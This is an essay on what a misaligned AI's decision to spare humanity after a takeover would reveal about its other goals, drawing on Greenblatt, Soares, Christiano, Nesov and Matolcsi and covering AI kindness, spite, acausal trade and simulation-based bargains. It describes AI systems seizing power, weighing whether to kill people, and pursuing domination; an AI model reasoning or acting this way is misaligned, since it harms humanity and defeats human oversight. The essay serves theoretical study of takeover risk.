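# What an AI's decision to spare humanity would reveal about its other goals

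## The scenario and the price of sparing humanity

Many AI risk researchers worry that AI systems could one day take control of the world from people. Most of the debate is about whether anyone would survive. A narrower question assumes that people do survive. Suppose an AI seizes power and lets people live, even though it could kill everyone at little risk and for a small gain. It then fills the rest of the reachable universe with its own projects. Does its sparing humans tell us anything about those projects?

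If an AI spared humanity, some people would take this as a sign that it had partly humanlike values, which would also shape what it built elsewhere. Others would answer that it might have spared humans in exchange for something, as a kind of insurance, or out of an attachment to humans that extends to nothing else.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) provides the basic terms. An AI is misaligned if it goes egregiously against its developers' intentions and no other group of humans controls it. A takeover happens when misaligned AIs seize effectively all the power of the civilization that began on Earth. This excludes cases where the AIs gained that power through deals with humans that they then largely kept. Sparing means leaving living humans alive after a takeover when killing them would be easy and would slightly benefit the AIs. Both conditions matter because an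 AI that could not safely kill us, or had nothing to gain by it, would reveal little by sparing us.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the resulting world. Humanity survives but is permanently limited to a tiny share of resources, perhaps Earth or a single star, while AIs take almost all of about four billion galaxies. In the long run, only matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit what a superintelligence can do, so people with one star's worth of matter might live very well but could never grow to match the AIs in charge.

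The figure of four billion comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), who worked out in *Eternity in six hours* how self-copying probes could spread between galaxies. Probes could reach 4.13 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 116 million at 50%. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives a larger total of about 20 billion, partly because it assumes travel at light speed and partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies. In this report, "cosmic resources" means all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach. The resources an AI would give up by sparing humanity are measured as a share of that total, so the exact number of galaxies makes little difference.

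### Why survival settles so little

Ord puts the number of reachable stars between 10^21 and 10^23. If humans keep one and the AI takes the others, then on any moral view that counts all future lives, wherever they are, nearly all the value at stake depends on what the AI does with them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes this view. In a discussion under his *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he wrote that he would not argue confidently against humanity getting a spare asteroid, an alien zoo or even a star, but that this mattered little next to the rest of the cosmos. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says in a footnote that losing all but a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale even if some happy humans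 lived on in a "terrarium".

*Introducing Better Futures* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, similarly puts misaligned takeover beside human extinction as a route to a future of roughly zero value. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from the research group Forethought, expresses the expected value of the future as roughly the chance of "surviving" multiplied by the expected value of the future if we do. Surviving here means avoiding a near-total loss of value, rather than people staying alive. A takeover that spared every person on Earth would still count as a failure to survive if the AI filled the galaxies with things of no worth. The same takeover might be classified differently if the AI shared some of what people value. The classification therefore depends on the AI's wider goals, and its decision to spare humanity might be a clue to them.

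Carl Shulman, replying to Soares, observed that most people care far more about whether they, their families and their society get killed than about who ends up with the cosmos. Soares guessed that they would change their minds on reflection. For anyone who does not, an AI's decision to spare humanity settles most of what they wanted to know, and what it implies about how the AI would use distant galaxies is mainly of theoretical interest.

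The scenario raises three separate questions. The first is whether an AI would spare us at all. Greenblatt guesses that about half of all living people would die, in expectation, after a takeover. The second is how good life would be for the people spared. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a fairly hopeful answer, on the ground that a superintelligence willing to keep humanity around would have no reason to do it badly. Yudkowsky and Soares are not hopeful, and imagine an AI that edits the people it keeps to suit its own tastes. The third question, and the subject here, is what sparing us would imply about the AI's other goals. How well an AI treats humans may not match what it does elsewhere, since it could give us excellent lives and fill the galaxies with something worthless, or confine us in poor conditions and build something wonderful everywhere else. Few authors have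 addressed this inference directly, so anyone who wants to assess it has to borrow arguments about whether we would survive.

### What the AI gives up

An AI would have to give something up to spare humanity, because humans are in the way. Soares lists the reasons an AI with no concern for us would kill us. It could burn the biosphere for energy. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors to capture its light, Earth would freeze. And humans, having just built one superintelligence, might build another that could become a rival. In a reply, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought humanity would most likely die because powerful AI systems were fighting each other and had to grow fast, or seize resources from humans, to win. He also thought collectors around the Sun mattered much less than the more mundane danger that industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill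 people as a by-product. Such industry might involve something like Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for launching intergalactic probes, which begins by taking the planet Mercury apart for solar collectors. They estimate that this would take 31 years under fairly conservative assumptions.

An AI that wants to keep humans alive must therefore work around them, which mainly means growing a little more slowly at the start. Greenblatt thinks this delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and that it accounts for most of what the AI would give up by sparing humanity. Christiano had earlier made nearly the same guess, "more like a month than a year", adding that people who expect a much more explosive takeoff should expect a delay of hours or days. Neither estimate comes from a worked model of the expansion. Guarding against a human-built rival would add little. Shulman reckons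 that several superintelligent police per human would not use many resources compared with keeping the humans fed.

Why should a month matter to a project that will run for billions of years? The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Each year some galaxies pass the point beyond which nothing sent from here, even at the speed of light, can ever catch them. Ord calculates that about three galaxies a year slip away like this, or one part in five billion of the reachable volume. The share lost stays nearly the same for much slower ships, down to about 2% of light speed. (The calculation relies on the standard cosmological model. If the expansion turned out not to accelerate, these limits might not hold.)

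By these figures, a month's delay loses the AIs about one part in 60 billion of cosmic resources, or roughly a quarter of one galaxy. A full year loses them a fifth of a billionth. Both fit Greenblatt's estimate that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of what they will eventually control.

Almost all of what the AI loses by sparing humanity comes from delay, and very little from giving up the Sun. In a month, between about 17 billion and 1.7 trillion stars pass out of reach, depending on which of Ord's star counts one uses. By leaving the Sun to humans permanently, the AI therefore loses about as much as it would by starting less than a thousandth of a second late.

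Even that may overstate what the AI would lose by sparing humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that the relative loss is what matters, and that it grows too slowly to justify a rush to the stars. The later paper adds that a year's wait would make up for itself if it made the spacecraft faster by one part in five billion. Likewise, if an AI had its own reason to spend an extra month on its designs before expanding, part of humanity's reprieve might involve no additional loss.

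The share of cosmic resources the AI gives up also depends on what it chooses to keep. Preserving Earth as a living planet takes the most, though Greenblatt still puts that at probably less than a billionth. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter would take less. Scanning everyone's brain and keeping only uploads, digital copies of minds that the AI can run or merely store, would take less still, perhaps a trillionth. On Ord's figures, that is equivalent to a delay of about two days. The uploads would need little material to store. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as bits, could hold the brain data of the whole population of Britain, which implies about 130 grams for all of humanity. However, Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it even on reflection, so an AI that keeps our data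 has not necessarily spared us.

Christiano points out that for present-day humanity, a trillionth is only about $100 a year. People spend far more than that protecting wild places and honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes raised a serious objection to treating this as a small sacrifice. The commenter argued that a billionth of the universe is still whole galaxies, each with a hundred billion suns, and that an AI could do a great deal with them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents just eats peaches, rather than setting aside one per cent of the pantry for apples. Greenblatt answered that "slight caring" meant being willing to give up a tiny share of what the AI owns, however much it could do with that share. An AI that merely preferred humans to no humans, other things being equal, would not qualify.

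Much of this disagreement depends on whether the AI has linear or diminishing returns. If its returns are linear, each further galaxy is worth as much as the last, so giving up a quarter of a galaxy is a real sacrifice. With diminishing returns, the four-billionth galaxy adds almost nothing, and the AI would barely notice the loss. Greenblatt's position does not strictly require diminishing returns, because an AI might also care about things other than the final arrangement of matter, as people do if they would refuse to kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy.

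Sparing humanity can also require a larger sacrifice from the AI for reasons unrelated to the size of the universe. Greenblatt mentions an AI so impatient that a month's delay now would lose it far more than a millionth of everything it wants. Several AIs might be racing one another, and a few days' lead could decide which gets most of the galaxies, so stopping for humans would be ruinous. Or the AI might be like most large organizations, which rarely act on their smallest priorities even when they have ample resources to do so.

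### Six reasons to spare someone

At a billionth of cosmic resources, a faint motive may be enough. Greenblatt names the AI's own preferences, trade with others who care about us, and the possibility that the AI is living in a simulation. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, adds several prudential reasons, among them hedging against an encounter with other powers and putting off acts that no one can undo. Divided a little more finely, the candidates are these:

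- The AI has broad humanlike values: its goals overlap with ours on many matters, including what is worth creating in the wider universe.
- It has a narrow care for the humans who already exist, which implies nothing about what it wants to create elsewhere.
- It follows a rule against killing, whatever else it is trying to do.
- Others pay it, either aliens it meets or agents it can never contact but whose behaviour it can predict (cooperation of this second kind goes by the name of acausal trade).
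- It wants insurance, in case it is inside a simulation whose makers reward mercy, or in case stronger powers later judge its record.
- Living humans are useful to it, as objects of study or as allies while it consolidates power.

An indifferent AI, meaning one that places no value of its own on whether humans live, could still spare us in return for payment, as insurance, or because we are useful to it. Greenblatt and Soares agree that an indifferent AI with no such outside incentive would doom us.

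### When an act is evidence of a motive

Suppose a property developer clears a large site but leaves one old oak standing. The developer may love trees, or the planning office may have insisted, or buyers may like greenery, or felling the oak may not have been worth the effort. How strongly the oak suggests a love of trees depends on how likely a developer who loves trees would be to keep it, compared with one who doesn't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying your earlier odds that the developer loves trees by this ratio gives your new odds.

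To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one developer in five loves trees, so the odds that a given developer does are 1 to 4. If the oak stands at the edge of the site, where keeping it costs almost nothing, 90% of the tree lovers might keep it, and so might 60% of the others. Tree lovers are then 1.5 times as likely to keep it, so seeing a developer keep the oak raises the chance that the developer loves trees from 20% to about 27%. If the oak stands in the path of the only possible road, saving it is very expensive. Perhaps half the tree lovers would still save it, but only 5% of the others would. Tree lovers are then 10 times as likely to save it, and the chance rises from 20% to about 71%.

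An AI's decision to spare humanity would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that it is indifferent to us and has no outside incentive to spare us, because such an AI would almost certainly have killed us. But the decision would do little to distinguish among the remaining motives, since sparing us seems to require so small a sacrifice that any of them might be enough. If it had meant giving up a tenth of the universe, weak motives would not have been enough, and we would learn much more from the decision. We would also learn more, though to a lesser degree, if the AI has linear returns, because then every galaxy it gives up matters to it.

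Even if sparing humanity required an AI to give up little, the ratio would not necessarily equal one. An AI would spare us for payment only if someone offered it and the AI took the offer seriously. An AI that kept us because we were useful might stop needing us. An AI with broad humanlike values might have its own reasons to alter the people it keeps, or to replace them with something it likes better. The probability of sparing us could therefore differ considerably between these kinds of AI.

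The oak example also shows that there are two inferences here, one from the AI's sparing humanity to its motive, and another from that motive to what it will build across four billion galaxies. Either could fail even if the other holds. For instance, you could know for certain that the developer loved trees and still know very little about the houses.

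## The case that sparing shows partly humanlike values

An AI that spared humans because it cared about them must have got that care from somewhere. On the view set out here, whatever gave it the care would probably have given it other human values too. At its strongest, the argument has five steps:

1. Concern for powerless humans is an unusual thing for an AI to have. Few possible goals include it, so an AI would be unlikely to acquire it by chance and on its own.
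2. Its likeliest sources are pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of mostly human writing; later training to behave in ways that people like; and deliberate attempts at alignment that partly succeeded.
3. All of these also affect the AI's other values. Human writing contains opinions about beauty, knowledge, fairness and friendship as well as concern for the weak.
4. An AI that turns out to care about humans has therefore probably absorbed other human values.
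5. Some of those values concern what is worth creating, so they would influence what the AI builds in other galaxies.

This is an argument from a common cause. A doctor who sees a measles rash expects a fever, even though rashes do not cause fevers, because the virus causes both.

Much of the support for these steps comes from Christiano and from Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. Both argued that an AI might well spare us, but neither drew conclusions about what it would do with distant galaxies. The last step extends their reasoning to that question.

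### Why an AI might be slightly kind

Christiano made his case in a long exchange with Soares. He defines kindness as caring about whatever weak agents exist and wanting them to get what they want. A kind person wants actual cows to have what they want, while someone who merely likes the look of cows might be happier with a field of prettier, cow-shaped objects. Soares calls kindness in this sense "pseudokindness" because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations.

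Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping the weak. He thinks humanity would collectively spend far more than a millionth. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, and asked why they expected AIs to be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

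Part of his case is that human preferences are numerous and varied, both between people and within each person. A mind with more unrelated preferences has more chances of ending up with a kind one. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an AI has a thousand unrelated preferences, each with a one in a thousand chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If all thousand preferences had a single origin, so that either all were kind or none were, the chance would be one in a thousand.

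A mind also loses almost nothing by being very slightly kind, so evolution and training select only weakly against the trait. Training might even encourage it, because an AI in training does well by being kind to humans. It learns to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and everyone around it expects it to seem kind. Christiano thinks humans, if anything, had stronger incentives to be unkind than AI systems do.

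Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans when they were not very intelligent, and might have made them less kind if it had kept shaping them as they grew more intelligent. AI developers do keep training their systems as they become more capable. But Christiano thought this would eliminate kindness only if kindness were a handicap in training. He could accept a chance of about 50%, or somewhat lower, that an AI would be slightly kind, but he said a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

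### One kind species

Humans are a single case, so they are weak evidence of how AIs will turn out. Perhaps accidents of history made us kind. By Christiano's count, Yudkowsky has listed about ten such accidents. For instance, our ancestors had to trade favours, were not clever enough to keep explicit track of favours and kinship, and used empathy to work out what other people were thinking. As Christiano summarizes the argument, aliens might have a 5% chance of being nice, and machine-learning systems would have almost no chance.

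Christiano replied that nobody had shown these accidents to be unusually good at producing kindness. If ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, other minds will presumably have their own influences, and the sum of many small influences tends to vary less from one species to another. It would be easier to believe that humans were exceptionally kind if our kindness had a single cause. He also pointed out that the claim that kindness should be rare is itself a guess about which minds are easy to produce, and he gave it less weight than the one real observation, which is humans.

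A related worry is that humans ask about kindness only because they happen to be kind, like a marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Christiano agreed that predicting AIs would like art because we do would be this kind of mistake. But any species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would kill them. Humans would have asked the question even if they were not kind, so their kindness is fair evidence about how an AI might treat them.

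Soares suggests in *Niceness is unnatural* that kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making it easier to form alliances. Other traits, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that potential allies could easily read, could have had the same effect. Empathy may also depend on a quirk of the brain. If people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI that modelled humans in some other way might never develop anything similar.

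A commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* accepted that human niceness grew out of such details, but thought they no longer mattered much. The commenter argued that the current design of human minds matters instead, and that developers could imitate it without recreating DNA or a shortage of calories. This seems a good reply for pretraining, because a language model learns from what fully formed human minds have written. It could pick up some of that design without going through the history that produced it.

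Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it on satisfying them in a way that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship. He described that wish as entangled with the rest of his values. Another participant loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not mind a future without chickens. Christiano thought most people were kinder than this suggests, and would try something else if the creatures they were helping objected.

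Soares gave his example as an objection, and he expects an AI's other values to distort any care it has for us. Yet the example also supports the third step of the argument, because in the one species we can observe, concern for the weak is mixed with friendship, growth and much else that people value.

There is still little evidence on whether kindness tends to go together with other humanlike values, such as a love of music. Humans can have both, but we cannot tell a real connection from a coincidence by observing a single species. We would need to observe several kinds of mind, including some that had only one of the two. Language models may provide some of this evidence, since researchers can train one value into a model and see whether others change with it.

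### When kindness points to other values

Christiano's point about varied preferences gives us more reason to expect humanity to survive, but it weakens the inference from an AI's care for us to its sharing our other values. If almost any complicated mind would be slightly kind, an AI could be slightly kind without resembling us in other ways. The common-cause argument is strongest if kindness is rare in minds that have not absorbed human values.

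The strength of this evidence depends on how likely an AI would be to care about humans without having absorbed many human values. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI has absorbed many human values, and an 80% chance that it cares about humans if it has. If an AI without those values has only a 2% chance of caring, the likelihood ratio is 40, and learning that the AI cares raises the chance that it has absorbed many human values from 30% to about 94%. If an AI without those values has a 40% chance of caring, the ratio is only 2, and the chance rises to about 46%.

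If Soares is right that kindness like ours depends on a long list of human peculiarities, then an AI with the same kindness has probably acquired many of them. So the people who most doubt that AIs will be kind should learn the most about an AI's other values from finding that it is kind. Soares could still answer that the AI's concern for us only looked like ours from the outside.

These calculations assume an AI known to care about humans, but the survivors of a takeover would know only that it had spared them. Christiano suspects that whether an AI would spare us depends more on considerations such as acausal trade than on intrinsic kindness, though he finds the two hard to separate. An AI that spared us only for reasons like acausal trade might not have absorbed any human values.

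### What else training would instil

Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, argues that even AIs that do not share human preferences will largely share our social and moral concepts, because developers will pretrain them on human data. He expects them to think like us in many respects. He was arguing that such AIs deserve some control over the future, whether or not they spare anyone, but the claim would also support the third and fourth steps here. Elsewhere he says that an unaligned AI's preferences will probably resemble those implicit in its training data without matching them exactly. He sees little reason to expect a goal as arbitrary as making the most paperclips.

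Barnett concedes that an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences, just as a novelist can understand cruelty without being cruel. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, gives a reason to think the concepts still matter. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors want to maximize their genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. An AI learns what "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" mean very early in its training, and Carlsmith thinks these concepts are more likely to shape its motives because later training can build on them. He still finds it quite plausible that AIs built with current methods will have strange motives.

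Barnett's claim applies to nearly every AI that learns from human text, including those that would kill us. The more confident someone is that he is right, the less they would learn from an AI's decision to spare humanity. Someone already 95% sure that the AI had broadly human values could become at most five percentage points surer. We would learn most from the decision if training sometimes passed on human values and sometimes didn't, and we had no other way to tell which had happened.

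The three sources of care also differ in how many other human values they would bring with them. Pretraining covers nearly everything people have written about, including art, mathematics and what our descendants might do in space, so an AI that got its care from pretraining could well have picked up views on what to create. Training to please people mostly concerns how to behave towards the person asking for help. Deliberate alignment might be narrower still. Carlsmith wants developers to focus on making AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, and mostly to avoid giving them long-term goals of their own. If that effort partly succeeded, the AI might be reluctant to kill people but have no humanlike views about what to do with other galaxies.

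Even some optimists about AI kindness do not expect an AI to acquire all human values together. Soares describes, but rejects, a hopeful view on which training among other agents tends to produce compassion and respect for what others want. An AI trained this way might cooperate with us and leave us a good share of the stars without sharing our taste in art or humour. On this view, kindness comes from the demands of living with others, so an AI's kindness would be weaker evidence that it shares the values people do not need for getting along.

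A further difficulty is that the takeover itself may be evidence that training failed to make the AI care about humans. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave only about a 1% chance that the AI would spare us because of preferences it got from training. The commenter thought developers would have to get many things right to make an AI care about humans for their own sake, in a way that survived superintelligence, and that if they had, the AI would not have taken over. Greenblatt is far more hopeful. He guesses there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 30% chance that it would have a large one, worth more than a thousandth of its resources, but his figures include motives from trade as well as from care.

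The commenter's point is strongest against the idea that alignment partly succeeded. It is weaker against the idea that humanlike values came from pretraining, which would shape an AI whether or not safety work went well. Seizing power also doesn't rule out a slight concern for the people who lose it, since conquerors have sometimes protected the temples and languages of those they conquered.

Soares also doubts that kindness would survive reflection. He imagines an AI that is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. If it noticed the inconsistency, it might drop the niceness instead of extending it to people out of sight. How long the AI has spared us could therefore matter. An AI that spared us in its first week might not yet have examined its goals. If it kept sparing us for thousands of years because it cared about us, at least one of its humanlike values would have survived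 reflection, and it would be more reasonable to think that others had too.

### The octopus civilization

Nesov compares the AI's situation to humans coming across a civilization of intelligent octopuses that they could keep alive and well with a trivial amount of resources and no danger to themselves. He thinks people probably wouldn't want the octopuses to die out or suffer. Pretraining on human data, or weakly successful alignment, might give AIs a similar attitude toward humans. He thinks that attitude would last indefinitely if the AIs also kept their values from drifting.

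Some of Nesov's readers thought humans were a poor model for an AI. One pointed to the treatment of indigenous peoples and to the species that people have not cared enough to save, and added that people can want something without wanting it enough to make it happen. Another replied that people do put some effort into saving endangered species and historic objects, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humanity going. Nesov argues that the species now in danger are those that people would have to give something up to preserve. He also argues that farm animals suffer as a side effect of people extracting something useful from them, and that a mature superintelligence would have no such use for humans.

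The comparison makes slight kindness more plausible, but it gives less support to the claim about galaxies. If humans spared the octopuses and then settled the universe, they would fill it with human things. Octopus scholars would be wrong to take their survival as a sign that people shared octopus tastes. They might reasonably expect people to treat other weak creatures decently in other galaxies, but they would still know little about what people would choose to build there.

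The AI's case differs from the octopus story because language models learn from human writing, while humans did not learn to think from octopuses. Inferring broadly humanlike values from the AI's kindness therefore depends on Nesov's account of where that kindness came from. Without that account, the octopus story is an example of caring about a species without sharing its other values.

### Spite and the love of power

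Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written widely on AI risk, asked Christiano why a misaligned AI that gave a trillionth of its concern to the wishes of whatever weak agents exist would not also have "1/trillion other vaguely human-like preferences", such as enjoying the suffering of one's enemies or enjoying arbitrary power over others. Anyone who accepts the common-cause argument has to answer this question. Dai thought that, from a purely selfish point of view, he might prefer the AI to kill everyone. He would then take his chances with copies of himself elsewhere in the multiverse rather than face whatever the AI's combined desires led it to do with humanity.

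Human values may come as a bundle, but the bundle is not necessarily good. Concern for the weak and cruelty are both human traits, and an AI that absorbed the first from humans could have absorbed the second in the same way.

Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about what happens to humans in ways that conflict with what we want. He was disputing only the claim that it would care so little either way that it would use us for atoms. He also thought that training would encourage spite much less in AI systems than evolution had in humans, because he saw little that an AI would gain from spite during training. If it learned to make threats, it would probably do so as a means to something else, not out of instinct. His estimate of a 50% chance of death already included AIs whose preferences about humans were incompatible with our survival.

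Dai suggested that spite could arise anyway if developers trained AIs against one another to make them more competitive, or tried to teach an AI a sense of fairness or justice. He also worried that Christiano's readers would imagine half of all takeovers ending in death and the other half in a small utopia.

Christiano's answer about spite deals with what training rewards, but it does less to address what an AI might pick up by imitation, which was one of his reasons for expecting kindness. The people whose writing an AI imitates include bullies, tyrants, and many ordinary people who have enjoyed a rival's downfall. An AI that got its kindness from imitating them could have got some malice too. Malice is less likely if the kindness came from rewards for pleasing people, but then the AI would also have had less opportunity to learn what humans think is worth creating. Imitation is therefore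 the explanation of an AI's care that would tell us most about its cosmic projects, but it is also the one that gives Dai's worry the most force.

An AI might seize power purely as a means to its other ends. But if its decision to spare humanity is read as a sign of human decency, its takeover could also be a sign of human ambition.

Greenblatt thinks training could leave an AI with harmful preferences about humans, because humans are so prominent in the training. He thinks these preferences are unlikely to cause many deaths, partly because an AI that reflected on them would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the people now alive. He puts the chance that active motives to kill would cause many deaths at about 8%, and the chance that they would cause extinction at 4%. He also thinks such preferences could make the universe somewhat worse than nothing,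 though probably far less bad than one that an AI had optimized for suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, is looking for ways to keep spiteful and sadistic goals out of AIs that turn out to be misaligned, according to a talk called *Plan B*.

Even a very small share of malice could do a lot of harm. On Ord's estimate of the number of reachable stars, an AI that devoted a trillionth of them to satisfying a desire to dominate would use between a billion and 100 billion stars.

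## The case that sparing comes from trade, insurance or usefulness

An AI that is indifferent to humans might still spare us. Suppose it wants only paperclips and values each one as much as the last. Soares stresses that such an AI would not cooperate with anyone out of fellow feeling. It would leave humans alive only if it expected to end up with more paperclips that way.

The AI must therefore expect some reward. If it would lose C paperclips by sparing humanity, and it sees a probability p of getting R paperclips in return, it will spare us when p × R is greater than C. Since C is probably less than a billionth of everything the AI will own, even an unlikely reward could be enough.

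### Selling humans to aliens

The argument that an AI would spare humans in order to sell them requires the least exotic reasoning. As the AI spreads out from Earth, it eventually reaches space held by aliens. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, puts the nearest expansionist aliens at least 100 million light years away, because closer ones would probably have conquered Earth by now. Some of these aliens may care about the species that built the AI and offer matter and energy in exchange for its humans, which the AI would use to make paperclips. An AI that foresees such a sale has a reason to keep humans alive.

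The AI might also keep us alive to show to aliens, without selling us. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that living humans could act as a character reference, since an AI that had tolerated a weaker species might seem a safer partner. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could establish trust more directly, by inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a third AI that both trust. The essay replies that an AI could safely show humans to a stranger of unknown strength, whereas it would be dangerous to let that stranger inspect its mind. But the essay concedes that aliens might struggle to check how the humans were really doing. If faking the evidence were easier than looking after us, the AI could kill us and send forgeries, and aliens who expected forgeries would not bother to ask for evidence.

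Soares expects sales to nearby aliens to matter more than any scheme involving simulations or distant bargains, but he still doesn't expect much from them. In his 2025 reply to Greenblatt, he called the outcome specific and narrow, and doubted it deserved a probability above one half. He also thought most versions would involve what people ordinarily call death. The AI might scan our brains and kill us, and billions of years later a buyer might run several copies in a zoo, or distort the minds before waking them. Selling humans therefore explains sparing them only if buyers would pay more for living people than for copies.

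### Deals with agents the AI will never meet

More strangely, the AI might spare us because of what someone does in a place it cannot visit or observe. Whether that makes sense depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose between actions.

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000 in an open box, and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. It put in the million only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind. Should you take both boxes or just the closed one?

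In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe evidential decision theory as the rule that you should choose the act that gives you the best distribution over outcomes. People who take only the closed box usually find a million dollars in it, so the theory recommends doing the same. Causal decision theory uses the same rule but holds fixed everything outside your control. Since the predictor has already filled the boxes, it recommends taking both. A third family, which includes functional and updateless decision theory, treats you as choosing what your decision procedure does wherever anyone runs or models it, including inside the predictor's head. Like evidential decision theory, this family recommends taking only the closed box. With these prizes, doing so earns more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

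Acausal trade resembles Newcomb's problem, with a distant civilization as the predictor and a pile of paperclips as the contents of the closed box. The civilization models the AI and makes the paperclips only if it predicts that the AI will spare its humans. An AI that follows evidential or functional decision theory could accept the trade. One that follows causal decision theory would refuse, because killing us would not change whether the distant paperclips exist.

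The distant civilization could even be human. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, the universe keeps splitting into branches, and in some of them humanity may succeed in building an AI that shares its goals. The humans in those branches could then work out what kinds of AI had taken over in other branches, and give up a few planets to make whatever those AIs want. In return, the AIs would leave a planet to the humans they had defeated. Both sides can gain because many people care much more about saving everyone on Earth than about owning a few more planets. However, Matolcsi points out that the survivors give up more planets than they save.

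Kind aliens might also take part. Greenblatt imagined civilizations insuring one another, with those that survive their own AIs using their resources to rescue those that don't. Soares answered that competent civilizations could see that they were competent and would have no reason to share the risks of careless ones, just as nobody joins a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker. Greenblatt replied that civilizations would not yet know how competent they were. A planet that currently puts its risk of AI takeover at 50% might learn after long study that the true figure was close to 0% or 100%, and it would want to sign up before finding out.

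### Soares on why nobody would pay

Soares's basic objection to such deals is that a trade needs two parties who respond to each other. He compares humanity to a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, a sophisticated agent would betray the rock, because the rock will do the same thing regardless. Soares thinks we will probably release an AI without being able to tell whether it would repay us, so it would gain nothing by doing so. If we understood its mind well enough to make our decision depend on its future behaviour, we could probably have built a friendly AI instead.

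This is a strong objection to a bargain between an AI and the people who release it. It doesn't apply to survivors in other branches, who would have superintelligent help in predicting what the AI did. Soares's most important objection to relying on those survivors is that there may be too few of them. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success should not conclude that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches, because the 20% may only reflect ignorance about how hard the problem is. If the problem is very hard, humanity fails in nearly every branch starting from today.

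In Soares's example, humanity survives only if 75 even-odds quantum events all go our way, so the branches with survivors have about one part in 4 × 10^22 of the total weight. Ord's range for the number of stars in the reachable universe includes 4 × 10^22. An AI that valued paperclips in proportion to the weight of their branch would therefore want the survivors' entire universe in exchange for one star.

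Matolcsi replied that the survivors could come from branches that separated from ours 200 years ago, or from any civilization similar enough to have had the same idea. He also argued that quantum chance helped decide whether Soares was ever born, so if 50 years of such chance could barely affect humanity's prospects, Soares's life's work could barely affect them either, and Soares would do better to buy malaria nets. Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would probably be enough if they began 50 years ago, since they could change who was born. He guessed that they would not be enough now, but said he had not thought about it in detail.

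Soares noted that going further back has a drawback, because survivors from earlier splits have many more doomed populations to rescue. Matolcsi answered that there would also be more survivors, and that only the ratio of survivors to doomed populations matters.

Soares raised two further problems. The survivors would have to guess what each AI wanted, which might be paperclips in one branch and giant gold obelisks in another. They might also prefer to use their resources for themselves, or other AIs might outbid them. Matolcsi thinks the survivors could solve the first problem by sampling fairly from the kinds of AI that humans tend to build, so that each AI could expect its own tastes to appear among the goods at about the right rate. As for the second, he plans to contribute some of his own resources and expects that others would too. He is probably right that a few enthusiasts would be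 enough if survival is reasonably common, but no amount of generosity would help if it is as rare as Soares fears.

### Insurance against being in a simulation

An AI that dismissed all of this might still worry about its own situation. Matolcsi traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted to the SL4 forum in 2007. It appeared later in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". Matolcsi's own version is a detailed proposal for what humanity should do if it survives:

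1. Use a small share of the universe to simulate many societies that are about to build a powerful AI, convincingly enough to fool an AI that is only just able to take over.
2. Watch what the AI does after it takes over. To pass, it must leave the humans unharmed, prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, and rewrite its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
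3. Give each AI that passes 10 planets in the real universe. One that fails can expect, at best, a server to run on.

An AI that takes over the actual Earth cannot tell whether it is one of the simulated ones. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is simulated. If it spares us, it has a 50% chance of gaining 10 planets and a 50% chance of losing one, for an average gain of 4.5 planets. If it puts the chance at 5%, sparing us gains an average of 0.5 planets and loses an average of 0.95, so the AI kills us. The break-even point is one chance in 11, or about 9%.

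The AI would lose more from delay than from giving up the planet, as the earlier estimates showed. Matolcsi accepts this and allows for a full year's delay, during which aliens might also claim territory. He puts the loss at no more than a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, and thinks enough people would contribute to a reward of about a ten-millionth. The reward is again about 10 times the loss, so the break-even point stays at about 9%.

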